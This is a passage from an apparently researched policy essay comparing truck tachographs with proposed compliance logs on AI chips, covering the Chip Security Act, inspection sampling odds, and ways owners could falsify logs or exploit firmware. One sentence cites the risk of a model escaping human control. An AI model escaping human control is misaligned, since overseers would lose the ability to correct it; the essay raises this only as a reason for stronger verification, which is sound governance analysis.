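Nvidia also planned to inspect chips at customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia had announced no penalties for companies that refused to comply. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that the company had not given a timetable or said exactly how it would check locations during audits.

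### The Chip Security Act

By early December 2026, the US Congress was close to requiring some form of verification of where exported AI chips are, but not of how their owners use them. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to combat chip smuggling to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*.

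The bill would require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Eastland also reports that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach the bill to the annual defence package. The final package had not yet been published or passed, so the bill was not law, but Congress had passed one every year for half a century.

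Earlier drafts show what that could mean. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the government several options:

| Option | What the government would learn |
| --- | --- |
| Periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site | Whether the chips are still there |
| Periodic certification by a US company that continuously controls the chips | The company's word that it can account for them |
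| Location checks through a trusted server | Roughly where each chip is |
| Another mechanism chosen by the Secretary of Commerce | Depends on the mechanism |

None of the three named options requires a log of a chip's use. The last might allow one, but only to detect smuggling. An August 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee (2025) was stricter about location and would have required every chip to have a mechanism that "permits location verification" before export. The committee's March 2026 text instead required a mechanism that could verify whether someone had illegally diverted the chip. An auditor could do that by counting the chips, without any new hardware. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) likewise listed audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible ways to comply.

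The March text of the Chip Security Act, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Department of Commerce up to a year after enactment to require the mechanisms. Within that year, the department would also have to issue a rule requiring reports whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, including when there was evidence of tampering. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that the audits need only be "periodic". An owner who knew the date could move incriminating equipment beforehand.

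The March text would also allow, but not require, the department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. This record would resemble part of the directory that Shavit's inspectors would need to choose chips at random, but his scheme would also need to include chips that stayed in the United States.

The industry has disputed whether location tracking is practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review interview in which Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips. He said they never put this in writing,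 and Nvidia did not comment. This dispute over location has little bearing on whether a chip could keep a reliable log of its work.

Location checks also can't reveal who is using a chip over the internet. A Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia without moving any of them. The Department of Commerce introduced rules against such remote access on 19 November 2026, and another bill in the defence package, the AI Overwatch Act, also covers it. A separate bill that the Senate passed in May, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would reward people who report smuggling (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). None of the published accounts of these measures mentions a log kept by the chip, although a record of large training runs could help enforce the limits on remote access.

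### A month of training on 10,000 chips

Suppose that a future rule requires companies to declare any training run of more than 5 × 10²⁴ operations. A company trains a model for 30 days on 10,000 chips, each of which performs an average of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second while active. The following log is invented and combines compute accounting with Shavit's fingerprints. An inspector who opened it on one chip might find these entries:

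| Field | Entry | What the inspector compares it with | What it leaves unproved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip identity | Serial number and public key | Register of owners | Whether the company has unregistered chips |
| Firmware | The same hash at both starts | List of approved versions | Whether that version has a security flaw, and which program the company ran |
| Time | 684 hours active, 30 idle, 6 without power | The company's schedule and electricity use | What the chip was computing |
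| Operations | 9.8 × 10²⁰ | The declared total, divided by 10,000 | Whether all of them served one model |
| Links | Seven chips in the same server; 2.5 petabytes sent over the network | Logs from other chips and switches | Which chips received the network data |
| Weight fingerprints | Days 4, 17 and 26 | The company's stored weights and transcript | Whether the transcript is genuine |
| Interruptions | Power cut on day 12 | Maintenance records | Whether someone altered the chip while it was off |

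If the other 9,999 chips did the same amount of work, the total was 9.8 × 10²⁴ operations, almost twice the threshold. The meters alone can't prove that the company broke the rule by not declaring the run, because it could claim to have trained two unrelated models for 15 days each. Each would have used about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold, and the readings for time, operations and network traffic would be the same.

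Inspectors could use the fingerprints to settle the matter. Shavit would require every run to begin with random weights generated from a short declared number, so inspectors could reproduce the starting point. If the second model began on day 16, the company should be able to show how two days of training led from random weights to those recorded on day 17. If the company had instead continued the first run, the weights would reflect more than two weeks of training, and it would have to forge a transcript to explain them.

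The run passed the threshold at about the middle of the month, so only fingerprints from the second half can show the excess. Each participating chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, so it has about a 78% chance of having saved at least one in those 15 days. If the company owned 100,000 chips and used only these 10,000 for the run, a randomly chosen chip would have about a 7.8% chance of holding such a fingerprint. Inspectors would need to examine 29 chips for a 90% chance of finding at least one.

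The cluster would save about 30,000 fingerprints in the month, which at 32 bytes each would take up less than a megabyte. But the company would also have to keep the weights that the fingerprints were computed from. If each chip's share of the weights took five gigabytes, these copies would fill 150 terabytes, in addition to the full copies in the transcript.

Checking the transcript would take longer than reading the log. If the company saved the full weights every six hours, the transcript would have 120 segments. Rerunning the training for three of them on a trusted cluster of 1,000 similar chips would take seven and a half days and cover 2.5% of the training. That might be enough to expose a largely invented transcript. But if the rule instead banned certain training data, such as material on building weapons, and the company had hidden its use in one segment, inspectors would have a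 2.5% chance of choosing that segment.

A genuine transcript would let inspectors test the finished model on the trusted cluster, and no meter reading could replace that test. It wouldn't show where the model went afterwards, because the company could copy the weights without leaving a trace in the training log, and others could then run the model on consumer chips that keep no log.

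## Which lessons carry over from trucks to chips

Anyone who cites the tachograph as a precedent for compliance logs on AI chips is relying on four premises:

1. A sealed device can keep a trustworthy record even in the hands of the people it could incriminate.
2. Occasional inspection of that record deters breaches.
3. Storing the record locally protects privacy.
4. The fraud that inspectors miss does a tolerable amount of harm.

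Each premise could hold for trucks but not for chips. There is fairly good evidence from trucks on how people falsify records, but little on whether inspections deter people from doing so.

### How data centres differ from trucks

| | Trucks with tachographs | AI chips with compliance logs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the device must detect | Movement | A forbidden amount or kind of computation |
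| Evidence from outside | Toll cameras, fuel purchases, witnesses | Electricity use and network traffic, which show how much work the chips did but not its purpose |
| Who might cheat | Drivers and hauliers, often with devices they bought | Large companies and states with their own engineers |
| Where inspectors find the device | On public roads | In closed buildings, often abroad |
| How many there are | About six million vehicles | Thousands of data centres, but far fewer companies that train the largest models |
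| What one missed breach costs | A tired driver on the road | Possibly a dangerous model that others can copy |
| How fast the harm comes | Within hours | After weeks of training, and then for as long as copies exist |

Several of these differences favour chips. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimated in an interview (Wiblin and Harris 2023, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*) that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably fewer than 30, were using more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months at a time. The number has probably grown since, but an authority could still know each of these organisations by name, whereas hauliers are too numerous for any transport ministry to do the same.

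*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of data centres use more than a megawatt, which is enough power to run about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Visiting 10,000 sites once a year would take about 40 visits every working day. EU inspectors stopped almost 5,000 vehicles a day in 2021 and 2022, but a data centre would take much longer to inspect than a truck.

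The supply chain also helps, because so few companies make advanced chips that a government could require a log in nearly all new ones by regulating those companies. *Computing power and the governance of artificial intelligence* describes computing power as detectable, excludable and quantifiable, meaning that authorities can find large installations, withhold chips from people who break the rules, and count the chips.

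Inspectors would find it harder to get access to chips than to trucks. A French officer can stop a Polish truck without asking Poland or the haulier, but no inspector can walk into a data centre in another country without permission. A seller could demand that permission in advance. According to Gamereactor's *U.S legislation to force foreign investment when purchasing AI chips*, which cites Reuters, the US government was drafting a rule in 2026 that would require foreign buyers of 200,000 or more chips to let export control officers visit the sites. A buyer could still refuse entry after the chips arrived. The seller's main remaining threat would be to withhold the next delivery, which matters less to a buyer who already has enough chips.

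### Whether the record would be trustworthy

The tachograph supports the first premise for one kind of fact. Its signatures make later edits to its records detectable, so most known fraud relies on false input, borrowed cards or altered equipment.

A chip might resist false input better than a truck does, because its meter could be on the same piece of silicon as the circuits it measures, with no cable or gearbox for anyone to interfere with. The inspector would also depend less on the owner's word, since attestation comes from the chip itself rather than from whoever operates the hardware, as MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's operator.)

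But even an accurate log may not show whether a computation was permitted. Nuclear inspectors can tell uranium for a power station from uranium for a bomb because the bomb needs higher enrichment. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors in a data centre would find no such physical trace to distinguish permitted computations from prohibited ones. The chip's own measurements may not be enough either, since *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) says it is very difficult to classify what chips are doing, even with plenty of data on their use and an owner who hides nothing.

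The tachograph measures driving but relies on the driver to declare rest and other work. Similarly, a chip would measure the number of operations it performs, but its owner would have to declare their purpose. A log could therefore support a rule on the size of training runs much better than a rule on what a model may learn.

Harack and colleagues offer a partial answer. A company can't easily prove that it did not train a forbidden model, but its chips can do only a finite amount of work, so the more of that work it accounts for, the less could have gone into undeclared training. Suppose the threshold is again the invented 5 × 10²⁴ operations, and a company's 100,000 chips together perform 9.8 × 10²⁵ operations a month. To show that an undeclared run above the threshold could not have fitted into that month, the company would have to account for about 95% of the month's operations. If it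 could have spread the run over a year, it would have to account for 99.6% of the year's operations.

That is a demanding standard for a cloud company with thousands of customers. It also works only if inspectors can check the explanations and know about all the chips. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that a country might produce chips in secret, but note that secret production would compete with known production for money and skilled people.

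### Whether occasional inspection would deter anyone

The evidence that tachograph checks deter drivers is mostly the opinion of the authorities that carry them out. The better argument for checking chips rests on the odds of detection. A single driver who falsifies 20 days has only about a 9% chance of an inspector examining any of them, whereas a large training run leaves evidence on thousands of chips at once. An inspector who arrives a month late can still read that evidence if it remains in memory.

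Suppose a share *p* of an owner's chips carry falsified logs, inspectors recognise a falsified log with probability *d*, and they read *n* chips chosen at random. Their chance of finding at least one falsified log is 1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. If 1% of the logs are falsified and inspectors recognise every one they read, reading 300 chips gives a chance of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. If they recognise only one falsified log in ten, the chance falls to 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or 26%, and they would have to read about 3,000 chips to reach 95% again.

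| 1% of logs are false | Reading 300 chips | Reading 3,000 chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspectors recognise every false log | 95% | Almost 100% |
| Inspectors recognise one in ten, independently from chip to chip | 26% | 95% |
| All the false logs use one exploit, which inspectors have a 10% chance of recognising | 9.5% | 10% |
| The forbidden work ran on undeclared chips | 0% | 0% |

The formula assumes that each chip gives inspectors a separate chance to notice something. This is reasonable if someone alters chips one by one and sometimes makes mistakes. It fails if the owner uses one software exploit on all of them, because the false logs will then be equally convincing. Reading 300 chips is nearly always enough if the inspectors know the exploit, and reading every chip in the building would not help if they don't. The extra 2,700 chips add half a percentage point to the chance of detection.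 An owner whose exploit works on every chip also has no reason to falsify only 1% of them.

Inspectors must also choose chips independently of one another. To save time, they might read all eight chips in each of 38 servers, 304 chips in total. If the false logs were also concentrated in whole servers, this would in effect be a sample of only 38. The inspectors would then have a 32% chance of finding a false log, even if they could recognise every one they read. Roadside officers lose coverage in the same way when they read a block of days from one driver.

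A large training run that breaks the rules is easier to catch through random inspections than a driver who cheats for one afternoon, because the run needs many chips. If a company used 10,000 of its 100,000 chips and falsified all their logs, reading the logs of 29 chips at random would give a 95% chance of including a falsified one. Even if inspectors recognised only one false log in ten, reading 300 would give a 95% chance of catching at least one, as long as the chance of recognising each was independent.

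Inspecting a sample of registered chips does not help find chips that are missing from the register. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* relays an estimate that smugglers took about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024, enough for 14 clusters of 10,000. Estimates of smuggling are very uncertain, and Kellerman mentions others several times higher. But the trade is plainly organised. The office of US senator Mike Rounds, who sponsored an anti-smuggling bill, says reports have identified at least eight networks with transactions of more than $100 million each, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. A smuggled chip with a built-in log would keep recording, but inspectors would not know where it was. Trucks rarely create this problem, because a truck without number plates attracts attention on a public road.

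Detection deters people only if a penalty follows. If a company has a 26% chance of being caught, the penalty must be nearly four times its gain from the breach. A government could impose that on a domestic company, or cut off its supply of chips, but no court can collect a fine from a state that breaks an agreement. Harack and colleagues argue that cooperation between states can still last if each can detect a breach quickly and respond, because a state that expects a prompt response has less to gain by cheating.

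Inspection on demand looks weakest when a breach can be completed quickly. If inspections came at random times, averaging one a year, the chance of one falling within a 30-day training run would be 8%. It would be 63% at one a month and about 99% at one a week. An inspection afterwards could still prove the breach, but by then the owner could have copied the finished model elsewhere. Harack and colleagues mention a similar calculation in nuclear verification, where the "breakout time", roughly how long a state would need to make a weapon, influences how often inspectors must check. For an AI training run, this reasoning suggests inspections every week or two, which begins to resemble routine reporting.

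### Whether local storage would protect secrets

Supporters of hardware verification see privacy as one of its main attractions. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* argues that without it, governments have to choose between giving up oversight and intruding on people's privacy. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warned in December 2024 that policing malicious uses of AI without export controls could require an intrusive surveillance regime, and described growing interest in hardware as a better compromise.

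In Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, Heim and his co-authors call compute governance a "double-edged sword" because governments could also use it to infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian rule. The tachograph supports this argument only in part, since local storage has limited bulk searches but has not stopped lawmakers from expanding the record.

A tachograph record contains nearly everything an officer needs to prove that someone drove for too long, but a chip's log might contain only counts and fingerprints, which reveal little by themselves. To interpret them, an inspector would need the weights, the training data or a detailed explanation, which are the owner's most valuable secrets. A small log on the chip therefore protects privacy only until an inspector has a question about it.

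States have refused inspections for similar reasons. Harack and colleagues cite Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations inspectors because he feared they would expose his security apparatus to foreign powers. They also cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification system partly because inspectors would have had to gather information on civilian biotechnology, potentially including trade secrets. A military that trained its own models might object even to revealing where its chips were.

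Some designs limit what inspectors can take away. The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that confidential data never leave the monitored building, even encrypted, and that inspectors receive only information both sides agreed on beforehand. This is stricter than the tachograph rules, which let officers download the whole record. But it requires trusting the equipment that examines the data instead of the inspectors, so each side would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with that equipment.

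Local storage might also let a cloud company read its customers' compliance logs, as a haulier can read its drivers' records at any time. Heim notes that Netflix runs on Amazon's data centres even though Amazon has a competing video service, because encryption keeps Amazon from seeing what Netflix does there. A log that Amazon could read would weaken that protection. The chip could encrypt its log so that only an inspector could open it, but then the cloud company could not check its own compliance, as hauliers must check theirs.

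### How much missed fraud would be tolerable

Regulators keep the tachograph system despite fraud. If 5% of trucks had a manipulated tachograph, the driving-time rules could still work for most of the other 95%. A missed breach may kill someone, but the rest that honest drivers take is still useful.

The tachograph precedent holds up reasonably well for rules on AI chips that would still be useful if some people evaded them. If a government wanted to know roughly how much computing power companies used for training, a few false logs would make its estimate slightly worse. If it wanted to slow the growth of a rival's computing power, each chip it kept from the rival would help, even if others got through.

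A 95% compliance rate would count as a success on the roads, but it is too low for a rule meant to ensure that nobody builds a certain kind of model. Suppose 20 companies could build it, and each has a 5% chance of doing so undetected in a given year. If the chances are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds that year (1 − 0.95²⁰). Once the model exists, its owner or a thief can copy it, and no later inspection can recover all the copies.

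A supporter could reply that no arms agreement has met such a standard. Harack and colleagues quote George Shultz, the US secretary of state, who told Congress in 1988 that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". He was defending a treaty on nuclear missiles that he thought inspectors could verify well enough. States have accepted much weaker verification when they thought a breach would matter less. They agreed to ban biological weapons without a verification system, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. But they held back from the Chemical Weapons Convention for decades, until they had worked out how to verify it.

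The answer depends on how dangerous a single undeclared model would be, and experience with trucks provides no evidence about that. People who expect AI to remain an ordinary commercial technology can accept the fourth premise. Those who think one model could enable a biological attack or escape human control have good reason to reject it and to want a mechanism that blocks the training run.

### Heim's doubts and the replies to them

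Heim supports using computing power to govern AI, which makes his doubts about on-chip mechanisms more telling. He sums up the history of computer security as "everything eventually gets broken", and sees the question as how much a break costs. He guessed that a way to listen in on iPhone conversations probably existed but would cost about $100 million, so only very important targets had to worry. States would consider AI important enough to spend that much.

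His example of what can go wrong is Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining. Nvidia designed the firmware on some graphics chips to recognise how Ethereum mining used memory and to slow the chip down. Recognition worked well because Nvidia knew exactly which algorithm to look for. Then the company accidentally published firmware without the limit, and in 2022 hackers stole some of the company's source code. People eventually got round the restriction.

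Heim drew two lessons from this. AI workloads are much harder to recognise than Ethereum mining, because their memory patterns vary with the size and design of the model, and developers could change them to avoid detection. It also matters a great deal whether someone has to alter each chip, perhaps by etching it with a laser, or can update the firmware on all of them. A $100 million firmware exploit used on 100,000 chips would cost $1,000 a chip, and using it on another 100,000 would cost almost nothing. He considered proving that a chip had *not* been used for training to be an open research problem.

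*TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, a post on the forum of Flashbots, a company that works with trusted execution environments (TEEs), argues that past security failures reflect weak demand for high security rather than a limit of the technology. Two of the attacks it discusses, Wiretap and Battering RAM, use a small circuit between a processor and its memory, much like the devices that drivers once hid in the tachograph's cable. According to the post, protections against such attacks had existed for a long time. Intel's SGX system once had one against replayed memory contents, but Intel dropped it because it slowed the processor down. This supports the argument about demand, but buyers of AI chips pay for speed, so manufacturers would also be tempted to drop such protections unless a law required them.

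A compliance log could also avoid depending on any single component. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks on each chip, so that an attacker could not unlock the chip by defeating just one. Using many blocks would make physical attacks much more laborious, but if the blocks shared a design flaw, one exploit might still defeat them all.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, propose an open-source design that outsiders can audit and that should resist tampering even by states. Open designs let both sides of an agreement look for flaws, and the tachograph's history suggests that this scrutiny is useful, since Anderson found weaknesses before the device went on sale. But O'Gara and colleagues list protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, among the open problems. *Verifying International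 Agreements on AI* finds that on-chip mechanisms offer the greatest insight into what chips compute but face "severe, unsolved" security challenges, some of them inherent in high-performance chips.

The most persuasive replies to Heim accept much of his case. The low-trust working paper requires guards, access controls and physical inspection as a precondition, so seals and signing keys are not the only defence. It proposes fitting existing data centres with equipment that could in principle be built from parts already on sale. Harack and colleagues think states cannot yet verify compliance with AI rules in data centres, but could within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme they describe needs dedicated verification hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have checked. Heim himself suggested on-site inspections to test whether a chip's mechanism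 still worked. He also preferred to keep chips with cloud companies, which could reset the firmware after each customer and cut off anyone who misused the chips.

These replies weaken the objection that hardware always breaks, because an attacker would have to defeat several different protections instead of one. They help less with recognition, because even with extra seals and guards, inspectors can't tell whether a correctly measured operation belonged to a climate model or a forbidden AI model without the owner's explanation and some way to check it.

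### Design lessons from the tachograph

All of the following are inferences from trucks, and nobody appears to have tested them on chips.

A tachograph's record is most convincing when it matches something the driver doesn't control. In smart tachographs, however, the vehicle unit itself makes the comparison with satellite data. For chips, someone other than the owner should compare the log with a second measurement from separate equipment. An electricity meter would be a good start. A thousand H100 chips draw about a megawatt, so a site that draws 10 megawatts could be running around 10,000 of them. If the owner has declared 5,000, inspectors should look for the rest. Network taps would be more informative but more intrusive.

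A second inference is that some inspections should be unannounced and random, since targeted checks on trucks have left the true rate of fraud unknown. Chip inspectors should draw serial numbers at random after they arrive, from every part of the building, so that the owner can't prepare a clean set. They should also have someone plant chips with falsified logs among the others, to estimate *d*, the chance of recognising a false log. The sampling formula is of little use without that estimate. The chip should keep all its entries for much longer than the usual gap between inspections. A tachograph doesn't keep its detailed speed record that long.

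Workshops are a weak point of the tachograph, which suggests that a chip scheme should audit the people who maintain it as closely as the people who own the chips. Maintainers would include technicians who replace parts, companies that repair servers, and above all the manufacturer's staff who sign firmware. Nvidia's accidental release shows that a careless employee can do more damage than a dishonest technician. Chips should keep logging during maintenance, unlike tachographs, which turn off several alarms in calibration mode. Inspectors could also test chips just after a repair, following the Dutch practice of immediately repeating a workshop's calibration.

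The tachograph's ageing ciphers suggest that keys should be replaceable, and the apparent lack of a mass trade in forged cards suggests that each chip should have its own. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a design that already includes an update process. Anyone who controls updates could install a false meter on every chip, so it would be safer to require approval from several parties and to record each update in the log. Owners should also face a short deadline for updates, because a company could train several models in the two years that some truck owners may wait.

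Finally, tachographs have come to record more over time, which suggests, again by inference, that legal limits on use should come before the hardware. A law on chip logs could list the permitted fields and purposes, require a new vote for each addition to the list, and bar cloud companies from using their customers' records. It could also require the chip to record who read its log and when, as tachographs do with control cards. The law would have to bind owners as well as inspectors. As with missing tachograph records, the penalty for a missing log should be at least as high as the penalty for the worst breach the log could have revealed.
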